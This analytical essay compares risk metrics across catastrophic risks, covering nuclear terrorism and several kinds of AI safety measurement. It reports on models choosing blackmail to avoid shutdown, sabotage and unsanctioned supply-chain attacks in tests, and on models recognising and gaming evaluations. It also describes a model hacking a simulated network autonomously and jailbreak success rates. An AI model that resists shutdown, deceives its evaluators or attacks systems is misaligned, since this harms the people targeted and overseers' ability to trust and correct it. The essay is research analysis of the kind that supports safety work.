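Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, and others reply that stealing the material is by far the hardest task, and that a group able to do it would probably be good at the rest, so the chances of success at each task are not independent. A group can also retry some tasks after failing. In 1977 the US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a small group without access to secret documents could possibly design and build a crude bomb if it had the material.

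Differences between groups have an enormous effect on Mueller's calculation. If 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance at each task, but one has a 90% chance, the average chance of completing all 20 is

0.99 × 0.5²⁰ + 0.01 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12%

That is about 1 in 820, well over a thousand times Mueller's figure, although the average chance at each task has risen only from 50% to 50.4%. The dispute is therefore about whether such a capable group exists or is likely to appear. Mueller can reply that nobody has found one. If police caught a group with enough uranium for a bomb, that would be strong evidence against his view. Another thirty years without a seizure larger than 3 kg would support it, provided that police kept looking.

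In 2006 Bunn published a model that gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, using inputs he considered plausible but uncertain. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the 20 years since would be about 50% (0.71²). If Mueller is right, it would be nearly 100%. The absence of an attack therefore favours Mueller's view over Bunn's estimate by a factor of only about two, but it makes estimates much higher than Bunn's hard to defend.

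More recent arguments for taking the threat seriously concern intent. Roecker (2025), who leads NTI's work on nuclear materials, points in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* to violent groups that want to speed up the collapse of society. The Atomwaffen Division, an American group that has since disbanded, expressed interest in nuclear weapons, and he reports that members plotted against a Florida power plant. He also describes an American soldier, Ethan Melzer, who gave extremists details of a base in Turkey that reportedly houses American nuclear weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 but decided against it.

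These cases are good evidence that some people want to attack nuclear sites, but weaker evidence against Mueller, because none of the plotters obtained material or began to build a bomb. Roecker adds that AI could help a group learn more quickly how to build one. That would make some of the later tasks Mueller describes easier, but the group would still need the uranium.

A single terrorist bomb would also fall far short of a catastrophe as defined here. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people. The catastrophic risk is that a government might mistake the explosion for another state's attack, or retaliate against a country it blamed. If one terrorist bomb in 100 led to a war that killed 360 million people directly, as in the largest Rutgers scenario, escalation would add 3.6 million expected deaths per bomb, about 36 times the Hiroshima toll. Neither the stock of material nor the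 index measures how governments would react.

### The four tests for stocks and scores

The world's stock of fissile material does not reliably rise and fall with the risk of theft, because removing a few tonnes from poorly guarded sites can reduce that risk more than removing hundreds of tonnes from well-guarded ones. The stock is a better guide to the risk from states, since a country with no spare material cannot enlarge its arsenal quickly. A higher NTI score probably means better protection on average, but differences of a few points between countries mean little because one regulatory item can be worth 8 points.

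Losing one bomb's worth of fissile material would barely change IPFM's total. The NTI Index can change sharply, as the American score did, but it may register a change in an institution long before security at any site is affected, and years can pass between editions. A sudden collapse in security would probably appear in news reports first.

The stock figure includes all known material but does not measure how well it is protected. The NTI Index covers protection and the local threat of terrorism, but Economist Impact states that it does not directly address smuggling. The index also relies heavily on assumptions about the military sites that hold most of the material.

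Measures of nuclear terrorism risk cannot be validated against an actual attack, but governments could test parts of the security system. They could stage mock thefts at sites that hold weapons-usable material, including military sites, and publish an overall pass rate without naming the sites that failed. They could also report how many sites hold at least one bomb's worth of material and how many of those could detect its loss within a month. These figures would track the risk of theft more closely than tonnes of material or treaty commitments do, but they would not help establish how many capable groups are attempting it.

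## What AI safety measures now

Mock attacks can show how well a nuclear site is protected, and they are also one of the main ways to test AI models. Researchers have models try to break into simulated computer networks and record how often the models succeed. They also measure models' general abilities, test whether models behave as their developers intend, and collect reports of failures in use. None of these results has the public standing of global temperature or the warhead total.

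### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The closest thing to a headline metric for AI comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score per model. In simplified form, the expected result on a benchmark is

result = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply results rise between easy and hard. If a is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty gets 88% and one 20 points above gets 98%. Another 10 points adds less than two percentage points, so by then the benchmark barely separates good models from better ones. Epoch therefore needs harder benchmarks, and it works out how much harder they are from models that have taken both old and new ones.

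Only the difference between two scores on Epoch's index is meaningful. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model, which did not reason at length before answering. Epoch's trend line gave about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. That is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

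This is only weak evidence that progress has sped up. The score is still just within the interval, and the scale may have changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, but the November newsletter lists it at 169. If recalculation raised the other leading models' scores by the same 3 points, it would account for half the gap.

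A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. High scores don't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

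The main difficulty for catastrophic risk is that nobody knows how many points make a model dangerous. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra is 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or less than four months of progress at the recent rate. The two models differed much more in tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### Attacks on a simulated company network

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges" for these tests, which are simulated networks where a model starts with some access and must reach a target without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model had solved that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second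 range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses that nobody intended. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so even this small sample shows that the model usually succeeds under these conditions.

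The test conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute noted that its ranges also had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, an intruder that sets off alerts might lose its access within minutes. The result is therefore much better evidence that the model can find its way through a hardened network than that it would succeed against a company with good defenders. Even so, the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

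Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes two of the security company's tests for AI models. FrontierCyber asks models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench requires them to plan and complete a whole attack. OpenAI has also measured how often its models refuse to help with cyberattacks when people use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

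| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Jailbreak requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |

Success rates at least doubled on most of these tests, but neither model solved any elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are poor predictors of how well a model will do.

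The last row matters as much as the others because it covers the model that the public can use. The share of jailbreak requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but a refusal rate alone doesn't show how well safeguards hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts may also get an attacker caught, because OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky.

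### A misalignment test and a separate audit

A capable model is more dangerous if it does harmful things that nobody asked for. Researchers use the term misalignment for behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. Anthropic describes measuring the success of research on misalignment as "enormously challenging". Researchers use benchmarks to test for particular failures, such as deception. They also run automated audits, in which a tool such as Petri searches for failures across many simulated situations.

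*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually direct check on whether such a test measures what it should. The test puts a model in a fictional dilemma. In one version, the model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In other versions, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The score is the share of cases in which the model takes the harmful option.

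Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. They also tried training in which a person faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Harmful choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
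| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test made the model look about 20 times safer on the test, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The advice data was much less like the test and 28 times smaller than the largest set, yet it produced the same test score and the best audit result.

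A passing score was therefore much weaker evidence of safety once the model had trained on similar cases. Suppose a safe model has a 95% chance of passing the test and an unsafe one has a 30% chance. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about three (0.95/0.3). If training on similar cases raises the unsafe model's chance to 90%, a pass hardly changes the odds (0.95/0.9). Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on these dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

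The experiment's audit is also a proxy and covers a finite list of failures, so it could miss the same problems as the test. Another limit is that Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models. Still, they show that two measures of the same thing can diverge, and that the gap depends on how the developer trained the model. The score can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the research sabotage version, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

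Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, because it shows only that training can carry over to new situations. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did so when it scored 0% for misalignment.

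Newer models don't always behave better. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims by tampering with software they rely on.

### Incident reports

Incident counts are the nearest thing AI safety has to an outcome metric. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news reports of harm, such as fraud with faked voices or crashes of driverless cars. As with laboratory accidents, the number of reports depends partly on the share reported, but it also depends on how much people use AI:

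Reports = uses of AI × chance of harm per use × share of harm reported

If AI use triples, the chance of harm per use halves and the share of harms reported doubles, the number of reports triples (3 × 0.5 × 2). Actual harm rises by half and each use becomes safer, but readers can't tell this from the number of reports without separate figures for use and reporting. Most reports also concern ordinary harm, which may have little connection with the chance of a catastrophe.

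Near misses would be more informative, and testers have reported some of their own. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software) that behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October 2026, the institute described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. The incident is useful evidence that an agent can go beyond its instructions even when specialists have set up the test. But to estimate how often this happens, we would need the number of comparable runs, since one incident in 1,000 runs is a much worse sign than one in 100,000.

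The share of incidents reported also depends partly on what developers choose to publish. When OpenAI described Astra's cyber abilities before release, for example, it added that the model "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models and had been attacked earlier.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies use some of these measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their safety frameworks list kinds of serious harm, the level of capability that would make each one much easier to cause, and the safeguards required once a model reaches that level. Anthropic, for example, sets such levels for chemical and biological weapons.

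A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Preliminary test results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical, and it strengthened the model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute considers the Zero Energy results support for a Critical rating, but they mainly concern the second criterion and come only from a simulation. Astra's failure on every elite challenge in FrontierCyber is some evidence that it did not meet the first criterion.

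Behaviour tests can act as thresholds too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. Such a rule gives developers a reason to improve the score, and Kutasov and colleagues' experiment shows how even well-intentioned developers could do so without making the model much safer.

A common criticism of safety frameworks is that they infer catastrophic risk from capability scores, although nobody has tested the link between the two. For cyberattacks, the chain would look something like this:

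Yearly risk = serious attempts × chance of getting past the model's safeguards × chance of breaching a defended system × chance that the breach becomes a catastrophe

The tests inform only the two middle factors, and only partly. If the last factor could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the same test results are consistent with risk estimates that differ 1,000-fold. A threshold based on capability alone could therefore be far too strict or far too lax.

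Companies have to decide before anyone has outcome data, which is a good reason to have thresholds but doesn't show that they are in the right place. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a cautious way to use an uncertain test. The link between crossing a threshold and actual harm is easier to test for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because real cyberattacks are common. If models above a threshold made a difference, successful attacks on well-defended organisations should become more frequent or more severe after such models spread. Defenders will have the same models, so a flat trend could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that defences kept up.

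### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who have only the public version of a model can struggle to measure it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some ordinary test questions. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that the older model answered on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Nobody could independently test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

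In autumn 2026 both leading American developers gave some evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

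Evaluators working inside a company would benefit most from learning how it trained its models. A low misalignment score means much less if the developer trained the model on similar cases, and outsiders usually can't find that out. Evaluators could also test models before release, with and without safeguards, and check whether a company discloses its incidents. But the access arrangements cover only two companies, and evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation may be slow to criticise it. Publishing reports that embarrass a developer, without long delays, would be good evidence of their independence.

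### The four tests for AI metrics

Higher capability means more danger if safeguards and defences stay the same, but they often change too. GPT-6 Astra was better at attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused more requests for them, so whether overall risk rose or fell depends on which change mattered more. A falling misalignment score is a good sign only if the developer kept the test and similar cases out of training.

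Cyber ranges are very sensitive to new abilities. Models went from their first success on a weakly defended network to regular success on a hardened one in only eight months. But a better model can't outscore one that solves Zero Energy every time, so the institute will need a harder range to detect further progress. The Epoch index leaves more room for higher scores, but a jump in one dangerous skill may move it by only a few points.

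The institute had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models by early December, but it expects to test other developers' models later. None of the measures covers how many people want to cause a catastrophe, or how well hospitals and power companies would cope with an attack. Outsiders know least about unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous.

Researchers have begun to validate some of these numbers against each other and against real work (Kutasov et al.; Hong), but nobody can compare them with a catastrophe caused by AI. A realistic next step would be to repeat Zero Energy with a live security team and without the setup error, which would show how many of the 12 successes depended on a head start and an unmonitored network.

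## Whether AI safety's lack of outcome metrics differs in kind

Repeating Zero Energy with a live security team would show how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, but not whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is rising or falling. Many people think this problem is unique to AI safety, because other fields can see whether they are making progress.

### Who holds this view and who disputes it

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes, 2022) that a good test result for an AI system could mislead. The system might have learned to hide its bad behaviour, or might behave well only while people were in control. Today's systems might be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, and later ones might be so far beyond human abilities that nobody could prepare for them. He wished AI safety were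 like car safety, where companies crash test cars, get a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do, and recall a model if they have missed something.

*We have no science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points to NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. Open Philanthropy, a funder, has worried that AI evaluations are not mature enough for governments to rely on. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter, observes that donors are unlikely to get useful feedback because the harms may lie in the future.

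None of these authors clearly claims that climate, pandemic and nuclear specialists in particular can see their progress while AI safety researchers can't. A user called CEvans came closest, commenting on Eevee's Effective Altruism Forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) that there are "no concrete feedback loops in longtermist work", meaning work to protect the long-run future. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, called this much too strong. His team can find out, for example, how much of a virus would appear in sequencing data if a given share of people had it. CEvans agreed that biosecurity was unusually clear compared with AI alignment, but replied that such results are still layers of proxies. To connect them to catastrophic risk, one also has to know how likely a catastrophic pandemic is and how much early detection would help.

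Karnofsky himself has since disputed the view that safety work lacks feedback. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he said of technical safety work, "If it works, you'll know it worked." Researchers can try to stop a model from reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it) and then count how often it still does so. He admitted that training might only hide the behaviour, but thought current models were unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on how much they were missing. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers have made progress measurable in many areas of alignment, but says they are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

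Both men work for a company that benefits if safety looks measurable, and researchers disagree about what the measurements show. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they grow more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models tend to pursue the appearance of success, and that this would eventually be catastrophic if left unsolved. The critics have shown that individual projects get feedback, as Kaufman's does, but CEvans's reply applies to those projects too, since nobody has shown how much they reduce the total risk.

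### The case for a difference in kind

When climate scientists disagree about climate sensitivity, they are mostly arguing about the value of one quantity in a shared model, whereas AI researchers disagree about which model to use. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that discussions of these risks often lack concrete steps from hazard to harm, and maps such steps for six risks. The maps show how a disaster could unfold but include no probabilities.

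Without an agreed model, people can read the same result in opposite ways. Years of testing without any bad behaviour would reassure most people, but Karnofsky points out that behaving perfectly might also be a hostile AI's best strategy, because people would keep giving it more power.

AI models also change within months. Companies launched four frontier models during Active Site's laboratory trial. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the current situation is broadly fine because companies have learned to observe surprising failures and work on them. But in *Import AI 461*, he warns that better alignment methods will be necessary before AI systems build large parts of their own successors (Clark, 2026).

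An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Collman and colleagues write that in mature fields the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment", whereas a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Carmakers have subverted tests, however. Volkswagen programmed some engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Road tests can expose that kind of cheating, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for AI because it would mean giving a model a real opportunity to take control.

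Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that there may be no smaller failures that teach people enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that science usually has unlimited retries, but AI alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try". In *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) he compares this to launching space probes. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The lander's designers had planned for mistakes, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more corrections.

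Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from experiments on weaker AI. But he argues that any system people can safely experiment on could not kill them, so it already differs from a system that could. Such an experiment is a poor test of the dangerous system, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion.

His critics are more optimistic about what those experiments can teach. In comments that readers of the essay quote, Paul Christiano expects to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", and Sam Marks suggests that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Much of this dispute can be reduced to one quantity, q, the chance that lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to a much stronger one:

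Chance of failure = (1 − q) × r + q × s

where r is the chance of failure if the lessons carry over and s is the chance if they don't. Suppose that 3,000 tests on weaker systems produce no serious failure, so that r is at most about 0.1%, and that s is 50%. If q is 10%, the chance of failure is about 5.1%. Ten times as many tests would reduce it only to 5.0%.

More testing of the same kind therefore hardly helps, and evidence about q accumulates slowly. If safety methods had carried over through five generations of models, the 95% upper limit on q would still be 45% (because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 30 generations. Both figures also assume that the next step resembles the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky denies.

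### The case for a difference of degree

The same applies to older fields. Decades without nuclear war may not predict how the next crisis will end, and lessons from COVID-19 may not apply to a much deadlier virus. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that, by definition, nobody can learn from failure with any existential risk. He adds that this alone need not be worrying, because the failure might be extremely unlikely. For example, a small experiment near a supervolcano is technically a critical try, but nobody expects it to cause an eruption.

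Older fields also face opponents who adapt and conceal. Deterrence depends on influencing governments that know others are watching them and have reasons to appear more resolute or more peaceful than they are. Governments also hide weapons, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

Strong theory and real experiments also do not guarantee good predictions. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the bomb produced 15, and the unexpected fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers survived this dangerous error and could correct it, so the case only partly supports Yudkowsky's critics.

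A correct causal model does not guarantee a useful metric. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The manuals prohibited the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display a key value that operators needed to avoid them. Preparedness scores, by contrast, were easy to read, but when the United States ranked first in 2019, no one had yet compared the scores with deaths in a pandemic.

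AI researchers have one advantage over nuclear analysts. They can copy a model, run it through the same situation thousands of times and examine what happens inside it, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with a different president. Leike reports that his colleagues found a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise when it was being tested. After they removed it, the model recognised tests less often and was also much less misaligned. This was a direct experiment on how a subject responds to being measured, which arms control inspectors can't run on a government, though it doesn't prove the model was safe.

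### Six fields compared

These ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence in each field. "Subject" means whatever people are trying to measure, such as the atmosphere, a virus or an opposing government.

| Field | Past catastrophes | Agreed causal model | Stable subject | Subject that adapts | Useful near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | None caused by people | For warming, but not for deaths | Mostly | No | Few |
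| Natural pandemics | Yes | Mostly | Partly, as new pathogens emerge | By evolution | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | None | Partly | No | Yes | Few |
| Nuclear war | None | Partly | Arsenals mostly, crises no | Yes | Several, but disputed |
| Nuclear terrorism | None | For making a bomb, but not for escalation | Mostly | Yes | Some |
| AI | None | No | No | Yes, perhaps including the model under test | Some, but they may not carry over |

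AI differs from the other fields mainly in its lack of an agreed causal model and in how quickly it changes. Engineered pandemics come closest on both, partly because AI is changing who could make a pathogen. Every field here except natural pandemics also lacks past catastrophes, and concealment matters in all of them except climate and natural pandemics.

Among the older fields, only climate has well-tested physics connecting its headline metric to much of the hazard, and the atmosphere cannot deliberately mislead the people measuring it. Treating climate as typical of those fields therefore exaggerates AI's disadvantage. AI is still unusual, because it has the weakest causal model and shares with engineered pandemics the least stable subject.

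AI safety may differ less from the other fields in what it can learn from near misses than it first appears. AI systems fail often, so researchers should have plenty to study, but some of the most important failures may go unrecognised. Karnofsky worries about an "AI Chernobyl" that looks like the work of a human user. Many business customers have agreements under which AI companies delete all records of their use of a model, so investigators might never learn what had happened. When people do notice an incident, they can still disagree about its meaning. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change, says many people saw a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a warning about autonomous AI. Others replied that it was a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off. Specialists have had a similar disagreement about the Norwegian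 rocket of 1995.

The AI row also combines several risks. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, the steps in Chin's map (a capable model, a release and mass deaths) are those of an engineered pandemic with AI added at the start. DNA screening tests and uplift trials are as useful for judging that risk as the risk of any other engineered pandemic. The case for a difference in kind therefore applies mainly to losing control of AI systems.

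For loss of control, the lack of outcome metrics would differ in kind if no amount of testing could change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. Suppose a safe model is 1.1 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass a test. One pass is very weak evidence, but 50 independent passes would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 117 (1.1⁵⁰). If a dangerous model can recognise every test and pass it, however, the two are equally likely to pass, and no number of passes changes the odds.

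Current models do not appear to have reached that point, since tests still catch many of them misbehaving. Windows on Theory reports no very significant scheming or collusion among models so far, so developers can use some models to monitor others. But Barak warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. AI therefore differs from the other fields in degree for now, but the difference could become one of kind for tests of behaviour. Evidence from inside the models might still help, just as satellite images can expose a military build-up that a government denies.

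Researchers could watch for this change. They already train some models to misbehave in order to study them. They could also give some models in each new generation hidden aims, then ask auditors to identify those models without being told which they are. A falling detection rate as models improved would support Yudkowsky. A steady rate would support his critics, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

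### What this means for tractability

People may be able to reduce a risk even if they can't measure the reduction. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. He considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, effort could greatly reduce AI risk, even though no metric could confirm that it had worked.

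Feedback still matters because it lets people stop doing what doesn't work. Suppose a donor has ten equally promising projects and ten years of funding, and only one project reduces the risk. Without feedback, the donor splits the money evenly and the useful project gets one year's worth of funding. If a perfect metric identified that project after the first year, the project would get 9.1 years' worth (0.1 + 9). A metric with a 30% chance of identifying it would raise the expected amount to 2.8 years' worth (0.1 + 0.3 × 9). But a metric that always pointed to a useless project would leave the useful one with 0.1 years' worth, which is worse than having no metric.

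A poor metric is therefore worth using if it does better than chance. Some may do worse, as the injury rates at BP's refineries suggest. Donors to AI safety often can't tell which kind they have, because they disagree about whether a project would help or harm. In the discussion under Eevee's post, Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at a fund for longtermist projects, compared two ways of reducing the risk. He gave a campaign for AI regulation a 4% chance of success and guessed that success would lower the risk by one percentage point, which makes the expected reduction 400 in a million. He estimated that a year of work by an average trainee researcher would lower it by less than 2 in a million. On these figures the campaign is worth over 200 researcher-years, but Larsen noted that a badly designed law might instead raise the risk by five percentage points. He called both estimates terrible,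 though better than nothing.

*AI governance work needs much better monitoring* calls the belief that policy work is too hard to measure "half right". Useful proxies exist, but none will settle whether slowing AI down is a good idea. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* proposes one such proxy, a forecast of whether, by the end of 2028, an outside organisation will take a costly action based on a project's work. This could identify research nobody uses, but it is a weaker guide to whether the research reduces risk, since governments and companies can also adopt ineffective ideas.

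Warhead totals are a poor guide to the chance of war, but the weakness of metrics in older fields does not make tests for AI misalignment any more accurate. Still, anyone who considers AI safety less tractable because its results are hard to see should judge preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics less tractable for the same reason. They should also be less confident that falling warhead totals or rising preparedness scores represent progress against catastrophe. Scouras's doubt about whether arms reductions raise or lower the risk of nuclear war is much like Larsen's doubt about regulation.

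A more prominent number for AI could also create problems. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that the 1.5 °C target focused attention and helped campaigners hold governments to account, but that many people came to see it as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The essay sees a similar fixation in debates about when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental tasks) will arrive. AI companies might also choose a number that flatters them. CFG warns that they already present gains in capability as progress on safety.
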